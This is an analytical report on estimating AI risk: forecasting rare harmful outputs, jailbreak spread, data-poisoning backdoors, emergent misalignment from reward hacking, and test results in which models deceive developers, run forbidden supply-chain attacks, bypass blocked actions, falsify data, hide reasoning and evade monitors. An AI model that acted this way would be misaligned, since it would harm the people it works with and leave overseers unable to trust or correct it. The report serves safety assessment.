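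Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the ones outside the margin must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But the average absolute difference between the forecast and true probabilities was less than 0.02, so for most of the enormous errors, both probabilities must have been tiny.

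The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated it in 72%. A safety team would probably prefer overestimates. But Jones and colleagues rightly treat both figures as signs of bias, because an unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time.

The Gumbel method's advantage over the bell curve was greatest for behaviour frequency, where its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 and the bell curve's by a factor of thousands. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test prompts, the Gumbel method's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20 and the bell curve's by a factor of about 300.

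For most of these results, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing a piece of the dangerous information, or a key word in that sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. This probability leaves out every other way the model could give the same information. It is also weak evidence of whether the model has the capability, because a language model assigns some probability to almost any sentence, true or false. The forecasts are therefore evidence about triggering, and P(C) still has to be estimated from capability tests.

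A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In cases where no test prompt produced the key word more than half the time but some later prompt did, the method forecast this 75% of the time. But 100 answers are too few to reveal much about elicitation probabilities far below 1%, so the method covered a much narrower range of probabilities, which left less room for large errors.

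Jones and colleagues also studied actions that a model might take without a malicious user, where the trigger is the setting in which somebody deploys the model. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a business sets up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions under these instructions. In 41 questions it could choose to gain power, in 33 to avoid being shut down, and in 33 to copy itself or important information elsewhere.

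The reported accuracy combines the three kinds of action, so there is no separate figure for power-seeking. On individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the harmful option were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no tested system prompt had made the harmful option the more likely choice, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller. The method underestimated the probability in about 24% of cases. Choosing an option in a quiz is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge (the section on experiments with models and agents covers more realistic tests).

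None of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered more than about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means forecasting across six. They expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it over that range.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If a harmful output appears once in a billion prompts, sampling will almost never find it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in cases where they could measure the true probabilities. They paired each of three very small language models with eight simple ways of generating random text. For each pair, they ran more than four billion random inputs to find next words that the model would produce with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested which methods could estimate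 those probabilities with only about 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then gives each occurrence of the output a smaller weight to correct for the change. Suppose an output occurs once in a million inputs, and the altered distribution makes every input that causes it 100,000 times as likely to be drawn. The output then occurs in a tenth of the samples, and weighting each occurrence by 1/100,000 gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

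Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton's other approach instead extrapolates to the rare output from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. It was less accurate in their tests, but it could help with a model that misbehaves only on an input nobody can find. Their experiments were much simpler than that case, with single words as outputs and inputs made of independently chosen pieces of text.

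Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They changed the model's internal activity so that it refused less often, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method removes much of the need for Jones and colleagues' fixed sentences. But it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It has also been tested only on small models with single questions.

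Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more likely steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten open-weight models and, using only prompts and answers, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper studies extremely long answers, which waste computing power, rather than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 prompt in 10 gets an answer of more than 1,000 words. The method generates variations on those prompts, and 1 in 10 of these gets more than 3,000 words. It then varies the successful ones, and 1 in 5 gets more than 10,000. By the chain rule, the probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500.

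The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared a new step-by-step method with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation from internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might therefore reasonably choose the older method.

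*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training models so that extreme-value forecasts of their highest risk scores become more accurate. A model whose failures are easy to forecast could still fail often, but its developer would have better warning.

### When real prompts differ from test prompts

Jones and colleagues randomly divided one large collection of prompts into a test set and a set to forecast, which gave both sets the same distribution. The distributions will differ in real use, so the reported accuracy is probably close to the best the method can do.

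Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewrite. (Variation of this kind is also what makes two safeguards fail together on the same hard prompts.)

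Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request in the second group also had rewrites in the first. The result shows that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

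A small group of unusual users can account for most of the risk. Suppose the test prompts have an average elicitation probability of 1 in a million, but in real use 1 prompt in 1,000 comes from a published collection of jailbreaks that work 5% of the time. Those prompts raise the average to about 51 in a million, so a forecast from the test prompts would be too low by a factor of about 50, even if the line fitted the test data well.

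Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. Eshra and colleagues describe a similar method at OpenAI for estimating how often undesired behaviour occurs in conversations resembling real use, though its estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. These methods work fairly well for unprompted misbehaviour, because businesses will probably keep setting up sales assistants much as they do now. They work less well for misuse, because past records contain few of the prompts that a more capable model would attract.

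Without a realistic sample, testers can still compare models on the same artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues do this using a random procedure to assemble the prompts, and warn against reading their probabilities as rates in real use. Their estimates varied substantially when they changed the procedure.

Attackers also adapt, but aggregate risk assumes that each prompt gets one answer and that nobody learns from the result. In the worked example, sending 100,000 prompts once each gave a little over a 10% chance of a harmful output. An attacker who somehow knew the best prompt, which had a 1.7% chance of working, could send it to the same model 100 times and have about an 80% chance of getting a harmful output.

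### One prompt, thousands of users

The usual way to learn which prompt works is to copy it from someone else.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. If 10,000 people who want a harmful answer each write a prompt and send it once, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.05. But there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them has written a prompt that can work. If that person tries it enough times to notice that it works, then publishes it, and everyone sends it once, about 5,000 people get a harmful answer.

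| What people do | Chance of any harmful answer | Expected number of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each sends their own prompt | 5% | 0.05 |
| Everyone copies a working prompt if someone finds one | 9.5% | 476 |
| The same, but the developer blocks it after 100 uses | 9.5% | 5 |

Ten thousand separate chances now depend on one event, the discovery of a working prompt. The expected number of harmful events rises nearly 10,000-fold because people copy prompts that have already worked. It didn't change in the example in the section on probability theory, where everyone shared an untested prompt.

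The aggregate-risk formula fails here for two reasons. The attackers have adapted, so their prompts are no longer separate draws from the tested distribution. Also, even an assessor who has read the prompt can't treat the 10,000 results as independent without knowing whether a filter will recognise the text. The filter will block every copy if it does, and may let every copy through if it doesn't.

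Behaviour frequency is still useful because it gives the chance that at least one of a given number of people will write a prompt worth sharing. The assessor then needs separate estimates of how widely people will share it and how long it will keep working. The last two rows of the table differ only in how quickly the developer reacts, which changes the expected harm by a factor of about 100.

Some prompts are worth sharing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which the institute's experts posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests to that system. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

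The effort required varied greatly. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one leading system, while another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of request.

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. This limits how many people can discover a jailbreak, but people who couldn't develop one can still copy it. The 7-hour figure is therefore better evidence of how soon the first working prompt will appear than of how many people will eventually use one. (The section on cyberattack and safeguard models covers the burdens that safeguards impose on attackers.) Assessors also cannot assume that more capable models will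 resist attacks better. In one comparison of models, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

A universal jailbreak also makes different kinds of harm more likely to occur together. Jones and colleagues made separate forecasts for their 19 substances, but one prompt that gets past a model's refusals in general could elicit harmful outputs about all of them on the same day. Treating the forecasts as independent would then greatly understate the chance of harmful outputs about all 19.

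Developers can limit the damage by watching for attacks that spread online and fixing the weaknesses they exploit. But a published jailbreak keeps working indefinitely on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

The institute calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works for many requests to one model. A jailbreak that also worked on other companies' models would make the models' failures correlated, and blocking it on one model would leave the others exposed. To make a combined estimate for several models, an assessor should therefore run the same published prompts on all of them and record which prompts succeed on more than one, rather than multiply the models' separate success rates.

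## Experiments on models and agents: shared training as a cause of dependence

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models makes their failures dependent. Training can also make capability and triggering dependent within a single model, because the data and practice that make it better at hacking can change how readily it hacks when nobody has asked it to. Capability and triggering can move in the same direction or in opposite directions, and developers have some control over which.

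### Two models a company might release

Suppose a company will release one of two models, with equal probability. The weaker model has a 0.2 probability of having a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 0.01 probability that something triggers the capability. For the stronger model, the figures are 0.8 and 0.1.

The joint probability of capability and triggering is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for the weaker model and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the stronger one. The average is 0.041. An assessor who averages each factor first gets 0.5 for capability and 0.055 for triggering, and their product is only 0.028.

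The correct value of P(T | C) is 0.041 / 0.5 = 0.082, well above the average of 0.055. It is higher because, if the capability exists, there is an 80% chance that the company released the stronger model, which is also more likely to be triggered.

The dependence comes only from the assessor not knowing the company's choice of model, as with the two valves in the nuclear example. Once the company has chosen, the correct estimate is either 0.002 or 0.08, depending on the model.

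Now suppose that the company gives the stronger model much better safety training, so that the two triggering probabilities swap places.

| | Weaker model (C, T) | Stronger model (C, T) | True joint probability | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering rises with capability | 0.2, 0.01 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Triggering falls with capability | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

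The product of the averages is the same in both rows, but the true risk is about three times as high in the first row. In the second row, the stronger model is also the safer one, with a risk of 0.008 against the weaker model's 0.02. It is four times as likely to have the capability, but its triggering probability is a tenth of the weaker model's, below the quarter at which the two risks would be equal.

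### Experiments that change the training

The clearest evidence on how training affects capability and triggering comes from experiments that change one part of a model's training and compare its behaviour before and after.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them. The broader misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

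Training changed the model's propensity in this experiment. The coding examples taught it nothing about enslaving humans, and GPT-4o could have written those answers before this training. An assessor who measured only capability would have seen little change.

Follow-up work suggests that a model's earlier training affects where this misbehaviour appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned on many questions, but more on some than on others. They could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after the fine-tuning from its internal activity as it read each question beforehand. If that holds generally, products that two companies build by separately fine-tuning the same base model could misbehave on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, but none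 produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied reward hacking, a problem that can arise by accident, whereas Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Sometimes the model reward hacks, meaning it gets the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to them.

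The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of runs. In another version of the experiment, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

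Propensity changed here too. But companies use reinforcement learning on coding tasks mainly to make models better programmers, so the same training can raise capability and, if the graders are weak, propensity. This could plausibly produce the positive dependence in the two-model example. Cheating also raises a model's score on the training tasks without improving its programming, so an assessor who relied on those scores would overestimate its capability.

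Outsiders can influence training as well. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker might publish documents that teach a model to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears (a backdoor). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data.

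The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share fell by about the same factor, but the attack still worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which did the work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that data poisoning may be easier than people had believed. The main experiments used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when given the trigger phrase. They are evidence that a trigger is easy to plant, but weaker evidence that an attacker could plant one that sets off a complicated harmful action.

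The poisoned documents changed triggering rather than capability, because every model can already produce gibberish. They also made the probability of a trigger depend on who knows the phrase. Ordinary users will almost never type it, and testers who sample ordinary prompts will almost never find it, but an attacker can use it at will. If several companies train on the same web pages, their models may share the trigger.

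### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, have been through many of the same tests. Comparing their results shows how capability and propensity have changed in models that people use. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any single change in training, because successive models from one company differ in many ways at once.

Sol and Astra differ greatly in cyber capability. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with modern defences and no deliberate way in. Sol did not take control of the network in any run. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

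This was easier than attacking a real company in some respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to reach on their own. The result also depends on the time limit. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, so Astra would have failed more often than not with a 24-hour limit.

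Propensity is harder to summarise, because the tests disagree.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a forbidden supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in office tasks, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
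| Followed improper instructions from an online message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag on a simulated coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The top row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and the other rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research ran the data-falsification test, and OpenAI ran the other five.

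In AISI's test, a model had to solve a very hard security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra invented fake identities, used them to deceive developers, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects outside the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Other AI models simulated the developers and projects. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so the 29.2% figure describes the model without one of its main safeguards. GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed an attack.

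The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could partly or wholly reflect greater skill, because completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try. Suppose both models started an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol finished about a fifth of its attacks and Astra finished nearly all of them. The completion rates would then be about 6% and 29%, with no difference in propensity. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate, so propensity probably did rise in this setting, though we can't tell by how much from the completion rates alone.

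The instructions affected the attack rate more than the choice of model did. The system card gives an earlier count from AISI's tests, in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. That is well below 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures cover different runs or define an attack differently. When AISI reworded the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. This reduced the rate thirtyfold, while the difference between Sol and Astra was less than fivefold.

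The replies the models received also mattered. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. An estimate of P(T | C) for an agent therefore has to specify the model, its instructions and who will answer its questions.

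### Did safety training lower propensity?

OpenAI attributes Astra's better results on the company's own tests to changes throughout training, from the composition of the data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The strongest evidence comes from the hacking exercises described in the section on adversary models, where Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did. The planted targets were about as hard as the easier problems in those exercises, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain Astra's restraint. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises for this test, although its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. If so, the training carried over to a situation the model had not practised.

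The coding simulation is the closest of these tests to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had each model redo the last step. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, for actions such as disabling a monitoring system or using a password without permission. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

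Part of this improvement may come from how misconduct was measured. OpenAI identified misconduct by having another model read the agent's written reasoning, and its system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misconduct or less evidence of it. Tests that score actions, such as the office tasks, don't have this weakness, but evaluation awareness is a problem for all the tests. Apollo Research considers its own low rates weak evidence either way, because Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in up to half of the samples.

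Halving propensity also doesn't reduce risk if capability more than doubles. In the two-model example, the stronger model was safer only because its triggering probability fell by a larger factor than its capability rose. Between Sol and Astra, serious flags in the coding simulation fell by a little over half, while success on Zero Energy rose from none of the runs to all of them. For harms that need that level of skill, the product of capability and propensity has very likely increased. For harms that Sol could already cause, such as deleting a user's files, capability hardly changed and the risk per task has probably fallen. The total number of these incidents would still rise if people gave Astra more than twice as many tasks.

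Training can also affect the last factor in the formula, P(harm | C, T). Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and OpenAI found that this control increased during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra's training therefore seems to have made it more capable, less inclined to misbehave in most tests, and harder to catch if it does misbehave.

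Anthropic found a similar decline in propensity in a simulated replication of an incident involving its model Mythos 5. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. Both models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

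Other results show no clear trend. The Decoder reports how often five models cheated in AISI's hacking tests by using shortcuts or forbidden actions.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 had 475 runs. If the others had about as many, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be chance, which suggests that cheating depends more on the developer's training methods than on how recent the model is. This inference is weak because it rests on only two developers.

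### Mistakes that models share

Training also links different models, even those without a common base model, because their developers use much of the same public text.

One way to look for the effect is to compare models' wrong answers. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, and each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers are systematically correlated across models, closely enough to sort the models into families by their errors.

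*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even though the measure ignores questions that either model gets right. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and good models may tend to choose the same ones.

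This evidence supports treating models from one developer as related when estimating P(C). If a test underestimates one of them, it may well underestimate the others. The evidence is weaker for P(T | C), because a mistake in an exam is different from a failure to refuse a harmful request.

Shared training also matters when one AI model monitors another. The monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent, just as the two safeguards failed on the same hard prompts. If stronger models make increasingly similar mistakes, replacing a monitor with a better model may help less than the new model's accuracy suggests.

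### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

The most direct attempt to combine such measurements into one number appeared in November 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, give each model a loss-of-control score, which is the product of three factors:

**score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion**

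Misaligned motive covers exploring beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and telling users what they want to hear. Harm-enabling capability covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring evasion covers recognising oversight, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage. Capability corresponds to C, and motive corresponds to the agent's propensity, which is part of T. Evasion mostly belongs in P(harm | C, T), because operators can stop an agent they catch.

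The researchers measured these 13 aspects with 29 sets of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. They averaged the scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages. For example, a model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.11. The 13 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models, scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The study did not include Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

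Models had similar scores for knowledge of dangerous materials, between 0.58 and 0.74, which Huang and colleagues attribute to how common such knowledge is in training data. Models recognised oversight fairly well, with an average of 0.71, but scored only 0.21 on sabotaging it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, yet Gemini failed more often in the simulations described below. Models may therefore have similar knowledge because they share training data, but behave differently because of each developer's later training.

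Some models could be run with or without written reasoning before they answered. Turning reasoning on raised the motive scores of three Qwen models by 18% to 33% and generally raised their capability scores, especially for autonomy. The same setting therefore moved both factors in the same direction, as in the first row of the two-model table.

Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios, each with 20 variations, to test whether the score predicts anything. In one, two agents share a computer that is low on memory. The scenario tests whether one agent shuts down the other's programs and passes this off to the monitor (GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model) as routine housekeeping. A run counts as a failure only if the agent takes the harmful action and the monitor misses it.

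Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. Across the 260 model-scenario pairs, scores for the aspects relevant to each scenario had a correlation of 0.57 with the failure rate. A straight line therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation between pairs (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Some of the rest is noise, because 20 runs give only a rough failure rate.

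The correlation of 0.84 is higher because averaging over 20 scenarios removes much of that variation. But it is based on only 13 data points, so even if the models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to one family and probably share much of their training, so the real range is wider.

### Why the score is not a probability

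A score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control or of any other event, because most of the 29 tasks don't measure the probability of a step towards harm. One part of the motive score is how often the model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which many users would welcome. Other tasks are science exams, and adding easier questions to them would raise the capability score, and therefore the final score, without making the model more dangerous.

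Huang and colleagues measured motive, capability and evasion in separate tasks, so the factors aren't conditional on each other either. They acknowledge that multiplying the factors doesn't show how they interact.

The scores don't even roughly match the failure rates in the simulations. No model scored above 0.17, but Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of runs. The correlation can be high anyway, because doubling or halving every score wouldn't change it. To turn the score into a probability, somebody would have to fit failure rates to scores on one group of models and check the predictions on another.

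Even a perfect prediction of these failure rates would not predict real events. Some scenarios push the agent strongly towards misconduct. In one, the standing instructions tell it to keep a secret copy of malicious code before deleting the original. An agent that complies is obeying an operator, so its compliance is not evidence of propensity. The failure rates could also be too low, because GPT-4.1 was both the monitor and the judge. The judge had more information and could inspect the system directly, but it might still miss the same subtle failures as the monitor, and those failures would not be counted.

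### Correlation and cause

Models with high scores tended to fail more often, but this doesn't show that the measured tendencies caused the failures. A developer that works more on safety might produce models that do well on the motive tests and in the simulations for separate reasons. The tests also overlap with the simulations. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor, and the sabotage tests already measure whether an agent can complete a risky task without the monitor noticing, which is close to the definition of a failure.

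Experiments that change one model and keep everything else the same provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good behaviour and tried three different targets for the training.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Failure rate | Average on general ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 86.2 |
| Trained on its single worst motive | 28% | 85.2 |
| Trained on its three worst motives | 25% | 85.7 |
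| Trained on all five motives | 25% | 83.5 |

Training on the three worst motives cut failures by about a fifth and hardly affected general ability. This is evidence that training aimed at motives can reduce failures, at least in one model. Like OpenAI's results, it also suggests that propensity can fall without a matching loss of capability. However, the training might have worked by making the model more cautious in general rather than by changing those three motives.

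The researchers also gave the monitor a list of the tricks this model was best at. That lowered the original model's failure rate from 32% to 30%. Failures fell from 48% to 37% in scenarios about competition between agents, and from 22% to 17% in scenarios where agents conspire. Because the overall rate fell by only two points, failures in the other two kinds of scenario must have risen, perhaps because the monitor focused too much on the listed tricks.

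Combining the monitor's new instructions with training on the three worst motives brought the failure rate down to 22%. If motive and evasion multiply, as the framework assumes, the expected rate is 0.32 × (0.25 / 0.32) × (0.30 / 0.32), or about 23%. But subtracting the two reductions from 32% also gives 23%. Testing whether the factors multiply would require much larger reductions.

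## Cyberattack and safeguard models: how risk is computed step by step

Unlike the loss-of-control score, risk models of cyberattacks multiply quantities with a plain meaning, such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attempt succeeds, to estimate damage in dollars per year. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the modellers account for the way these quantities depend on each other.

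### Four factors and a benchmark

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published an early set of such models in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind of attack:

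**Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate by half, and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage more than doubles to about $47.5 million a year, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

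The number of attackers and the number of attempts belong to triggering. The modellers account for capability by estimating every factor for an AI system with a stated level of performance on a benchmark.

Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk in a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using past attack statistics and reviews by cybersecurity experts. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

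Next they ask experts to imagine an AI system that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty at least nine times in ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to such a system would be to write a particular kind of malware. They repeat the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives five estimates of the factor, each conditional on a different level of capability. When a new model comes out, an assessor can use its benchmark results to find the corresponding estimates.

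### Steps that make the next step likelier

The probability of success is the hardest factor to estimate, so SaferAI divides the attack into steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, moving between computers and stealing data. The attack succeeds only if every required step succeeds.

Suppose an attack has five steps and, across all attackers, each step works half the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5⁵, or a 3% chance of success. But an attacker who has completed one step may be much more likely to complete the next, because they are probably skilled and may be able to reuse a method that worked. If the first step works half the time and each later step works 90% of the time once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33%. The first calculation is too low by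 a factor of about ten because it uses overall success rates instead of the conditional ones the chain rule requires.

Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for

**P(step i | step i − 1 succeeded, benchmark performance)**

and multiply the answers. Conditioning on the previous step alone is enough if nobody can complete that step without having completed all the earlier ones. An expert who forgets this and considers only the previous step will give too low an estimate. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and complete any step 90% of the time, while the other half complete any step 10% of the time. The true chance of completing five steps is about 30%. An expert who remembers only the latest success would put each later step at 82%, which gives a total of 23%. SaferAI's models limit this error by fixing the attacker's level of skill in each scenario.

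At some steps, an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, such as phishing or a software flaw. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is lower than if they were independent, as with many attempts at one capability. SaferAI's formula for alternative routes assumes independence, so it may overestimate the chance of success at those steps.

### When experts disagree about every step

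Steps can also be related because the assessor is unsure how capable the AI system is. A simulation can account for this by drawing one benchmark result per run and using it for every factor that depends on that benchmark. The probabilities at all of those steps are then higher in runs where the AI system is more capable.

Disagreement between experts creates a similar problem. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 0.1 chance of success while another gives each 0.8. Averaging their answers for each step gives 0.45, and multiplying the averages gives 0.20. Multiplying each expert's own answers first gives the attack a 0.01 chance of success for one expert and 0.64 for the other, which average 0.33. With four such steps, the first method gives 0.04 and the second gives 0.20, five times as much.

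SaferAI avoids the lower figure by drawing every factor in a run from one randomly chosen expert. Nuclear analysts handle state-of-knowledge correlation similarly, by using one failure rate for similar pumps. This method preserves each expert's optimism or pessimism across the factors, but it also lets one expert dominate the average. In the two-step example, the expert who said 0.8 accounts for 98% of the 0.33 average. Someone who saw only that average would not know that the other expert considered the attack almost impossible.

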